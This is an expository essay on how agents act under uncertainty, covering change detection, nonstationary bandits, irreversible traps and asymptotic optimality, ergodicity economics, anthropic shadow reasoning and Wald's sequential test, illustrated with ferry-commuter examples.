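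If no change ever happens, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^b days, where b is the threshold. With a threshold of 6.9, that average is at least 1,000 days, and the agent detects the new timetable after about five weeks. Raising the minimum average to 10,000 days requires a threshold of 9.2 and lengthens the delay to nearly seven weeks. Each tenfold reduction in the rate of false alarms adds about twelve days to the delay.

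The daily gain of 0.19 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two situations, a measure of how quickly one can tell them apart from data. As Halme and Koivunen explain, when false alarms are very rare, no method can have a delay much shorter than the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, divided by this divergence. This is another result about a limit, but CUSUM is also optimal for any chosen rate of false alarms if one judges methods by their worst-case delay.

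Small changes take much longer to detect. If the new timetable raised p from 0.3 to only 0.4, the divergence would be 0.023, and the delay at a threshold of 6.9 would be roughly 300 days. An agent with a one-year deadline would probably reach the deadline before the alarm.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the change is too small to see in a plot of the data. After 500 observations, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later, which is faster than the average delay of around 200 at that threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster to a real change, but in this run it gives a false alarm at observation 112. How much a delay matters depends on the process, since 60 observations take two months at one a day but only a second at 60 a second.

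Similar trade-offs arise in software that monitors prediction models. ADWIN, a widely used detector, splits its window of recent data in two and signals a change when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a Hoeffding-type bound. *When to Retrain* (2026) tuned ADWIN's tolerance for false alarms and found that a setting of 0.002 produced none before the change, while the stricter 0.001 occasionally missed an abrupt change. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), one popular implementation of ADWIN runs its test only once every 32 observations by default, which adds to the delay. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes.

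An agent with a prior for the date of the change can use a Bayesian rule that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. Each day the agent updates the probability that the change has happened, and it raises the alarm when that probability reaches, say, 95%. If the prior is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The standard version of either method also requires the agent to know what p will be after the change.

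### When changes keep coming

Small changes take longer to detect, but they do less harm each day. Suppose the agent keeps stating the old p until the alarm, and we measure regret under squared loss as before. A jump of 0.3 adds 0.09 to regret each day for about 36 days, or 3.2 in total. A jump of 0.1 adds 0.01 a day for about 300 days, or 3.0 in total. The totals are close because the daily regret equals the square of the jump, while the delay is roughly inversely proportional to that square.

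*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies an agent that faces such changes repeatedly. Every day, the agent must estimate the current average of a noisy process. The average stays constant for a while and then jumps, on dates and by amounts the agent doesn't know. Earlier work usually assumed the jumps were large enough, or far enough apart, for the agent to detect all of them. Gafni and colleagues drop that assumption, so the agent will miss some jumps.

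A missed change makes the next one harder to find. Suppose p is 0.2 for 100 days, 0.6 for 50 days and then 0.3. If the agent misses the jump to 0.6, it will treat all 150 days as one period and estimate p as 0.33. The fall from 0.6 to 0.3 then looks like a fall of only 0.03. More data normally help an agent detect a change, but here the 50 days at 0.6 make the fall harder to detect because they bring the average close to 0.3.

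For each date since its last restart, their algorithm compares the average before that date with the average after it. If the largest difference, adjusted for the amount of data on each side, exceeds a threshold, the algorithm restarts. Otherwise it predicts the average since the last restart. The threshold rises slowly with time, so that false alarms remain rare however long the agent continues. The agent must know how noisy the observations are, but it doesn't need to know the number of changes or when it will stop.

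Gafni and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't try to detect every change, since small or brief ones do little harm. They prove that a missed change causes only limited confusion, because only weak evidence can go unnoticed for long. With S changes in T days, the total regret is at most of order (S + 1) log T, for a fixed noise level and a fixed limit on jump size. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which is that every method has regret of at least order (S + 1) log(T/(S + 1)) in some such world.

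If p jumped every 385 days and someone told the agent each time, the agent could start afresh and lose about 1.6 in each period, as it would with a fixed p, or 16 over ten periods. It would lose more if it had to detect the jumps itself. If p instead drifted by 0.001 a day, the agent would lose a similar amount, about 18 over 3,850 days, even with the best window.

If the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of days, the average regret per day still goes to zero. If changes keep coming at a fixed rate, total regret grows in proportion to time, so the daily average stays above zero.

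In tests on records of computer usage at Amazon's cloud service, the algorithm had less total regret than a sliding window or an average that gradually discounts old data. The ferry example again shows that a guarantee that holds forever makes detection slower. With a 5% allowance for false alarms, the algorithm would need about 220 days to notice the jump from 0.2 to 0.6, so it would miss the 50-day episode. Missing it would add about 5 in squared error, three times the total for a whole year with a fixed p. In some of the simulations by Gafni and colleagues, a constant threshold seemed preferable when the agent knew its deadline and the deadline was not far away.

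### Agents that see only what they choose

So far the agent has observed the ferry every day, whatever it predicted. But a commuter who can take either the ferry or a bus over the bridge learns only about the one they take that day. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and call each option an arm. The agent has to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring the others. When the options can change, the agent has to keep exploring, because the bus may have improved since the commuter last tried it.

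Regret is usually measured against an agent that picks the best option each day. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) summarize the known results in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*. If the world goes through L stable periods, good methods have total regret of about √(LT) after T days, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the options drift by a total of V, the lowest possible total regret is about V^(1/3)T^(2/3). That averages to about (V/T)^(1/3) per day, the cube root of the average daily drift.

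An agent might look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this idea, called satisficing, in 1956. Suppose the commuter wants to arrive on time on at least 80% of days. The ferry is on time on 90% of days and the bus on 70%. Regret is now the shortfall below 80%, so it is zero for each day by ferry and 0.1 for each day by bus. If the world does not change and at least one option is above the standard, some methods keep total expected regret below a fixed limit, however long the agent continues. A commuter using one of them eventually stops taking the bus.

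Zhang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that a single change can break this guarantee. In their hard cases, one of two options is above the standard and the other is equally far below it, and they swap at an unknown date. For every method, there is such a case in which regret grows at least in proportion to log T. With L periods, the best possible regret is of order L log T.

The reason resembles the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the ferry falls from 90% to 70%, the commuter can learn this only by being late. A commuter who gives up on the ferry after a fixed amount of bad evidence will sometimes do so by chance when the ferry hasn't changed. Over an unlimited future, these false alarms and the bus trips that follow would increase without limit. To keep them rare over T days, the commuter must require an amount of evidence that grows with log T, and collecting it after a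 real drop means riding a ferry that is no longer good enough. With CUSUM and a threshold of ln T, detecting the drop would take about 39 days for T = 385 and about 54 days for T = 3,850.

If the commuter knew the date of the swap, they could start again then and keep a constant bound for each period. The bound also stays constant when one option always meets the standard and no option ever falls from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. It therefore holds even if a bus might improve, but it can fail if a ferry might get worse.

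The word "peril" in the title is a little strong. In the example, ten times as many days add only about 1.5 to the loss from detecting the swap, and (log T)/T still goes to zero. For an agent with a fixed deadline, log T is a constant. The result matters more because it means an agent can never trust an option completely. However well the ferry has done, the commuter has to keep checking whether it is still good enough.

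With many options, the world may change before the agent has tried each of them once. In *Quick-Draw Bandits*, Everett, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare the number of options with the number of trials the agent can make before the results become outdated. If there are sixty routes and results stay useful for fifty days, a commuter who tries one route a day never has current results for all of them. They assume that similar options give similar results, so each trial also tells the agent something about nearby options, and they give trials less weight as they age. This can't help when the options have nothing in common, but on a set of real advertising data it gave a 65% relative improvement over the next-best method.

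### Current effects and past averages

Sometimes the agent needs to know how much better one option is than another. For example, a health service deciding whether to keep paying for a treatment needs to know how well the treatment works now. The average effect over the whole trial can be positive even after the treatment has stopped working.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculate how much worse an agent's results become when it must gain this knowledge. Their agent picks one option each round and wants good results. It must also state an interval for the current difference between each option and a reference option. With high probability, all the intervals must contain the true differences, and in the second half of the period none may be wider than w. The agent knows in advance how fast the options can change.

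The smallest regret that any such agent can guarantee is, in order of magnitude, the sum of three terms. The first is the usual regret from learning which option is best, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The second comes from keeping up as the best option changes. The third comes from measuring current effects. It is the number of options, times the number of trials needed for an estimate of width w (proportional to 1/w²), times the number of times the agent must make the estimates. If the options change at a limited rate, and each by at most L over the whole period, the agent must make them about 1 + L/w times. Halving w therefore multiplies the third term by four in an unchanging world, and by up to eight in a changing one.

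Even if the same option is best throughout, measuring the others still worsens an agent's results. An agent interested only in results would soon stop trying them and lose nothing, but its information about them would get older every day. To find out how much worse they are now, it has to use them, and each use means passing up the best option. An agent that doesn't know whether the best option will stay the best has a further reason to keep trying the others, since otherwise it wouldn't notice if one became better.

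In one of Sahu and Wells's simulations, an agent chooses among three options for 300,000 rounds, and the first option is always the best. By their formula, the agent must set aside about 15,000 rounds (5%) to try all three options in turn for intervals of width 0.4, and about 132,000 rounds (44%) for width 0.2. A second version of their method stops measuring an option as soon as its interval is narrow enough, which saves many trials when the agent already has good forecasts.

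Sahu and Wells show that an agent that keeps its regret low can't always learn from experience that the world changes slowly and then report narrower intervals. Suppose one option succeeds a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, and these rates never change. An agent that rarely tries the worse option can't rule out that that option improved for a while between trials, so an honest interval has to stay wide. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can adapt its estimate to an unknown rate of drift partly because it doesn't have to report how wrong that estimate might be.

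Sahu and Wells also analysed data from HeartSteps, a 42-day study of a phone app that encouraged people to walk. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send each available participant a suggestion to be active. The outcome was the logarithm of one plus the number of steps the participant took in the next 30 minutes. Averaged over 6,061 decisions, a suggestion raised this outcome by 0.13, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.27.

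The effect declined during the study, which that average does not show. When Sahu and Wells fitted a straight line, the effect was 0.51 on the first day, equivalent to about 66% more steps, and fell by 0.018 a day, reaching zero after about 27 days. A designer who looked only at the average might keep sending suggestions in the sixth week, when the fitted effect is negative. A straight line is a crude description, and the effect late in the study is uncertain, but separate estimates for each week also show a decline.

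They built a simulation from smoothed daily averages of the HeartSteps data to test how far back an agent should look. In the simulation, the outcome was whether the participant took any steps, and the true effect was known for every day. They estimated the current effect from windows of different lengths and checked how often intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so.

| Window, days | Intervals containing the current effect |
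|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% |
| 7 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91.4% |
| 14 | 86.1% |

Longer windows give narrower intervals, but they increasingly describe a past effect. Sudden changes could make a long window worse, but the simulation contains none because it uses smoothed averages.

A one-day window works in this simulation because it pools about 147 decisions from 37 people. An app that learned from one person, with at most five decisions a day, would need at least 29 days to collect as many. On the fitted line, the effect falls by 0.54 in that time, which is more than its size on the first day.

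## Errors that cannot be undone

A commuter who tries the bus again to see whether it has improved risks nothing worse than arriving late. Learning by trial depends on mistakes being this minor, because the agent must be able to use what it learns from early bad choices to make better ones later. If one of the boats in the harbour sinks with everyone aboard, a passenger who chose it cannot use that experience to choose better next time.

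*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, where someone destroys the robot on average once in 100 trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always goes direct completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points, while a robot on the safe route keeps earning. The better route therefore depends on how many trips the robot will make. The direct route has the higher average total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route does for 23 or more.

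That calculation requires knowing the 1%. A robot that had to learn the danger from its own trips would get its first clear evidence when it was destroyed.

### Traps and asymptotic optimality

If the agent might fall into a trap it cannot escape, no method can keep regret low in every possible world. Suppose a harbour has two boats that look the same. One sinks on its first trip, the other never sinks, and the agent must board one. Whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least a 50% chance of boarding the wrong boat on the first day in some version of this harbour, where the versions differ only in which boat sinks. If each safe crossing is worth 1, its expected regret in that version is at least T/2 after T days, an average of at least 1/2 per day however long it runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) rejects sublinear regret as a general standard for this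 reason.

A weaker standard is asymptotic optimality. Let V(h) be the reward an agent can expect from now on, given its history h, with later rewards counting for less. Let V*(h) be the most that any agent could expect after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world in some class,

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap's average over time goes to zero. Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, meets the weak standard.

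Both standards start from the history the agent has actually had. An agent at the bottom of the harbour can expect zero reward, and so could any other agent in its place, so the gap is zero. Every policy therefore counts as optimal once the agent is in such a trap, including the policy that led it there. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent's results with what was possible at the start.

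### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the standard itself pushes agents towards traps. Their agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the strong standard, the argument goes as follows:

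1. Suppose the agent boards the old boat three times and then never again.
2. One of the computable worlds is identical to the real one, except that a fourth trip on the old boat brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the fourth trip, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and acts the same way in both. In the imagined world it passes up the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
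4. To be asymptotically optimal in every world, the agent must therefore keep trying everything. In any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, it must follow every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often.
5. If one of those courses of action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

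With probability 1, then, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognizable opportunities for it stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, though they grant that the term wouldn't suit a chess program. They reason that an agent in the real world that can't destroy itself must have lost a great many ordinary abilities, like a patient in a mental hospital who may not have a pen. The term is open to question, because the theorem applies equally to an agent locked in a cell and to one kept from falling by a railing.

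The theorem requires an assumption called No Heaven, that nothing the agent can do in the real world has a value approaching the maximum. An agent that already expected nearly the maximum could stop exploring, since no imagined world could offer it much more. The result also depends on which worlds the agent considers possible. An agent that could rule out from the start any world in which the old boat leads to paradise would not have to board the boat. For the weak standard, the result covers only dangers available on a lasting fraction of days.

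Like the convergence theorems for Bayesian agents, this theorem gives no time by which its result must occur. The known asymptotically optimal agents explore less and less often, so an agent with a one-year deadline may well reach it unharmed. The theorem is a stronger objection to asymptotic optimality as a standard than to any particular agent, because it shows that meeting the standard in every computable world requires taking every available risk repeatedly.

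### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that maximizes its expected reward, given its prior, doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example, restated here as a choice between a ferry and a new tunnel. The ferry gives a reward of 0.5 every day. The tunnel gives 0 while it is closed and 1 from the day it opens, but the commuter can find out whether it is open only by driving there. The commuter gives probability 1/2 to the tunnel never opening and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its opening on day i, which is 1/4 for day 0 and 1/12 for day 1. Each day's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous day's.

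On a scale where a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, trying the tunnel once on day 0 and returning to the ferry if it is closed is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

That beats always taking the ferry, so the commuter should explore early. If the commuter tries the tunnel on day 100 and finds it closed, the probability that it will ever open is then 1/103. Another attempt is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the ferry's 0.5. Taking the ferry gives no new evidence about the tunnel, so the calculation stays the same on every later day and the commuter never goes back.

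If the tunnel opens on day 101, the commuter, having stopped looking, will get half the possible reward forever. The commuter has given up asymptotic optimality and, if the tunnel does open, sublinear regret as well. But at the start the commuter gave a probability of only 1/204 to the tunnel opening after day 100, so stopping was a good choice by the commuter's own prior. The example contains no trap, and looking can at worst make the commuter miss a ferry. The case for stopping is stronger when looking could be fatal. As a child, one researcher wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and he was right not to test it.

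Whether it is wise to stop depends on the prior. Leike gives an example of a bad one, which he calls a dogmatic prior and which can be built around any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. For every world the agent considers, the prior includes a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The twins together get 99% of the probability. Breaking the rule is therefore worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows it as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Its experience can't correct the mistake, because an agent that follows the rule sees the same things in each world as in its twin. An observer who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell whether its caution was justified.

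### Worlds that allow recovery

Leike also proved that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret in recoverable worlds, where an agent can recover from its mistakes, given minor conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards. Thompson sampling achieves sublinear regret under these conditions. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts well from wherever it is, and if its early mistakes don't leave it permanently worse off, it also ends up doing well compared with an agent that made none.

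How long recovery takes still matters. Leike cites a regret bound by Auer and colleagues for worlds with a limited number of situations, all of which the agent can reach from any other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound after t steps is

dS√(At),

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one situation to another. Doubling the recovery time doubles the bound, and with a trap, d is infinite. For an agent with a deadline, a slow recovery can be as bad as none. If a mistake takes two years to repair, it is effectively a trap for an agent that has one year.

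Cohen and colleagues compare this with bringing up children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. When nobody has made the world safe in this way, the agent has to limit its own exploration (or put off an act it can't reverse), and every way of doing so has a cost:

- The agent can take only actions that will probably let it return to where it was. It then never finds anything good that lies beyond a one-way door, and it needs to know which doors are one-way.
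- It can practise in a simulator, but the real dangers may be different.
- It can aim for something more cautious than the highest average, such as the best result under the worst assumptions that fit its data. If the dangers turn out to be imaginary, it has given up reward for nothing.
- It can learn from someone who already knows the dangers, if such a person exists and has the time.

Cohen and colleagues develop the last idea in an agent they call Mentee. Mentee sometimes hands control to a mentor instead of exploring by itself, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires that Mentee's prior include the mentor's true policy and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

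The agent Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better on average over 20 runs than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

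Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor, who may perform badly, and again only in the limit. Its exploration is safe, but it can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognize danger, but a mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous plan only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to see the danger when the agent attempts it.

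### One history and the average of many

An agent can also do lasting damage without falling into a trap. Suppose it starts with $100 and bets all its money on a fair coin every round. Heads adds 50% and tails removes 40%. The average result of a round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the agent typically loses about 5% a round. After two rounds it has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but the agent is ahead in only one of the four cases.

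After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150 and the median is 52 cents. More than half of that average comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 tries. An agent gets only one history, and it will almost certainly not be one of these. Losses are hard to recover because they shrink the stake for later rounds. After losing 40%, the agent needs a 67% gain to break even.

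The agent can do better by betting only part of its money each time:

| Share of money bet each round | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| Half | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 | 69% |

Betting a quarter gives the fastest typical growth, about 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues describe a test in which a widely used learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, had to learn how much to bet. It lost less than an agent that bets everything, but still ended with less than it started with.

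A process is ergodic if the average over many histories at one moment equals the average over time in a single history. The money in this bet isn't ergodic, and the dispute is about what this means for expected-utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. In that theory, an agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and picks the option with the highest average utility.

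The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues, who call their programme ergodicity economics, object that this average covers many imagined histories, but the agent will live only one. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) proposes judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) points out that an agent whose utility equals its wealth will accept the coin bet every time, even though its utility will almost certainly shrink, and concludes that people who maximize expected utility don't maximize utility.

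The two approaches agree for some utility functions. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the bet, because each round changes its utility by an average of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.053. Peters and Adamou show that maximizing long-run growth is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if the utility function suits the way wealth changes. The suitable function is the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, and wealth itself when they add. They therefore think an agent's circumstances should determine its utility function.

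Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected-utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions and can apply to a choice made only once, so nobody has to experience the average. They also give a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Each round of process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. Process A has the higher average growth rate, but process B leaves the person with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time.

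This example works because the growth rate describes behavior in the limit. Peters and Adamou's criterion refers to the outcome after a long enough wait, but B is more likely than A to be ahead for about the first 6,900 rounds, so someone who has only three rounds should choose B.

The dispute is older than ergodicity economics. Gamblers know the growth rule as the Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, and *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) names the economist Paul Samuelson among its most prominent critics. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, quotes Samuelson and Robert Merton's objection to writers who hoped that the law of large numbers would let them replace everyone's utility function with the logarithm. Toda also calculates the share of wealth an investor should put into a risky asset. Ergodicity economics and expected-utility theory give the same formula,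 except that expected-utility theory divides the share by the investor's aversion to risk, so an investor twice as cautious as the logarithm implies would invest half as much.

Toda's harsher charge, that the programme is untestable, is less convincing, since he accepts that one could in principle check whether investors choose the share it recommends. He is more convincing when he asks what it recommends to someone who must decide how much to spend and save over a lifetime. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) objects more broadly that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology.

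*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment in which people avoided risk more when gains and losses multiplied than when they added, as ergodicity economics predicts. Doctor and colleagues question this reading. The participants made 312 choices in each condition, and their payment depended on ten of them picked at random. Outcomes that multiply are harder to judge, and people tend to be more cautious when they can't work out the odds.

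Expected utility is useful to an agent with a deadline because it applies to any number of rounds. But the agent has to supply the utility function, and an agent that values every dollar equally will accept bets that nearly always end in ruin.

### What survivors can infer

An agent that is still making decisions has never had a fatal outcome, so its record may understate the risk of one.

Sampling only survivors clearly misleads in some cases. Suppose a commuter asks 100 passengers on the quay whether they survived their trip on the old boat. All of them will say yes, however dangerous the boat is, because anyone who drowned isn't there to ask. If the commuter had picked 100 people before they sailed and all of them came back, that would be good evidence that the boat is safe. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point about centenarians who eat a Mediterranean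 diet. They are strong evidence about the diet if a researcher chose them at random when they were young, but weak evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

It is less clear what an agent can infer from its own survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it makes natural disasters look rarer than they are. They develop an idea from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, such as a huge volcanic eruption, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe is

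PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11, and the true chance is 5.5 times as high. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues would place no confidence in historical estimates of events that nobody could survive. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts and eruptions, which rely largely on the Earth's own record.

Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Hut and Rees had been reassured by the survival of the Earth and the Moon through about 4.5 billion years of more energetic natural collisions. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no one would exist to observe any other outcome. They prefer an estimate by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, which uses the ages of planets to avoid this problem.

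Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but rejects the conclusion, because long survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a chance P of an eruption before each generation, and life survives any eruption with probability 0.1. After eleven generations, people find that one eruption has occurred. The table compares how likely this is if P is 1/2 and if P is 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Odds |
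|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

The anthropic shadow argument uses only the second row. Survivors of a dangerous world would see few eruptions, but dangerous worlds rarely have survivors. With both rows, the evidence favours the frequency that people observed.

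Thomas then imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen life there end. The Martian would use both rows. A human who knows the same facts differs only in knowing that they are the human, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change the estimate of P. An agent that took its own survival as given before weighing any evidence would drop the first row and bring back the anthropic shadow. Thomas thinks this would be a mistake, but acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

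The same disagreement affects estimates of how long humanity will last. Thomas discusses work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who found that humans were about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the natural extinction risk was 1 in 100 million a year than if it was 7 in 100,000. They worried that a species may need a long time to become able to study its past, so any species that can do so will find that it has already survived for a long time. To allow for this, they also made estimates that take reaching that stage as given. In those estimates, if humans had reached it only now, the 200,000 years would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that reaching that stage is itself evidence of low risk, and that including this evidence restores the original figures.

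If Thomas is right, an agent can use its own clean record much as an outside observer would, with the same limits. After 1,000 safe crossings, it can rule out a risk above 0.3% per crossing with 95% confidence. The true risk is probably above zero, even though the observed rate is zero. The record also covers only the risks the agent has taken, so 1,000 crossings on one boat are little evidence about the safety of a boat it has never boarded.

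## When to stop collecting evidence and decide

A passenger who watches a boat from the quay risks nothing, but each day of watching delays any crossing. At some point the passenger has to stop watching and decide whether to board. Bernoulli's advice to wait until more is known doesn't specify how much more.

Statisticians working on weapons tests found a precise answer during the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) describes the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, whose members included Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald. According to QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, the Navy had told a captain to compare two designs of an ordnance device by firing a number of test rounds fixed in advance. He told the group he doubted this was a good rule, because an experienced officer could often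 see early on which design was better. Friedman realized that the captain's doubt raised a hard statistical problem, and Wald soon solved it.

An agent that stops as soon as the results look clear will often stop on a lucky run. Wald's test lets the agent check after every observation because it requires enough evidence to account for the repeated checks. Confidence sequences make the same allowance for estimates.

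### How Wald's test works

Suppose a commuter has to buy a yearly ticket for either the ferry or the bus. The ferry is late on either 40% or 60% of days, and the commuter thinks these equally likely. The ferry ticket is the better buy if the figure is 40%, and the bus ticket is if it's 60%. The test goes as follows:

1. Start with odds of 1 to 1.
2. After a late day, multiply the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After a punctual day, multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.
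3. If the odds reach an upper limit, decide for 60%. If they reach a lower limit, decide for 40%. Otherwise watch for another day.

A late day and a punctual day cancel out, so the odds depend only on how far one outcome leads the other. If the commuter stops when either leads by eight, the odds are 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1.

The error rate follows from those odds. Any record that ends with eight more late days than on-time days is 25.6 times as likely if the ferry is late on 60% of days as if it's late on 40%. The chance of correctly deciding for 60% is therefore 25.6 times the chance of wrongly deciding for it. The two hypotheses are symmetric, so the chance of error, e, is the same under both, and 1 − e = 25.6e. This gives e = 1/26.6, or 3.8%.

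If the ferry is late on 60% of days, the test takes 37 days on average. The lead of late days grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a day. When the commuter stops, the lead is +8 with probability 0.962 and −8 with probability 0.038, for an average of 7.4. Dividing 7.4 by 0.2 gives 37 days.

A commuter who fixes the number of days in advance and goes with the majority needs about 76 days to reach the same error rate. The sequential test saves time because most records become lopsided well before then. But the test has no maximum length, and in about 8% of cases it takes longer than 76 days. It also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is correct. If the ferry were late on half of days, the test would take 64 days on average and then pick one of the two wrong figures at random.

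In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with the same two error probabilities, this test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof confirmed the captain's hunch, at least for someone who can keep collecting observations until the odds reach a limit.

### What one more observation is worth

The commuter has to choose the limits in Wald's test. Choosing them well means comparing how much one more observation is expected to improve the decision with what is lost by deciding later, whatever is decided. The value of the observation is the expected improvement minus that loss.

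Suppose the wrong ticket costs the commuter $100, and each day without a yearly ticket costs an extra 25 cents in single fares. Before any observations, the chance of choosing wrongly is 0.5. After one day it falls to 0.4, because the commuter chooses according to what happened that day. This reduces the expected loss by $10, so the first observation is worth $9.75 after subtracting the cost of the delay.

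A second observation, taken alone, costs the commuter 25 cents and cannot improve the choice of ticket. Say the ferry was late on the first day. If it's late again, the commuter buys the bus ticket, as before. If it's on time, the odds return to 1 to 1 and the two tickets look equally good, so the commuter gains nothing by switching. The chance of error stays at 0.4.

Two more observations are worth having, though, because two punctual days after a late one would change the choice. The chance that the majority of three days is misleading is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 0.35, compared with 0.4 for a single day. That reduction is worth $4.80 before the cost of delay. After that cost, the two extra days are worth $4.30, or $4.43 if the commuter decides after the second day whenever it agrees with the first.

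A commuter who looks only one day ahead will therefore stop after the first day and choose wrongly 40% of the time. To do better, the commuter has to consider whole sequences of future observations, including the chance to stop partway through. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues showed in 1949 how to do this by working backwards, according to QuantEcon. The commuter finds the best choice for every possible record on the last day, then uses those results to decide whether to continue on the day before, and so on back to the start.

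With no deadline, the best rule at these costs is to stop at a lead of eight. On average, the commuter then loses $3.76 through wrong choices and $9.25 through waiting, or about $13 in total. If the commuter had to fix the number of days in advance, the best choice would be around six weeks, with an average loss of about $20. If each day of delay cost $1 instead of 25 cents, the best rule would be to stop at a lead of four.

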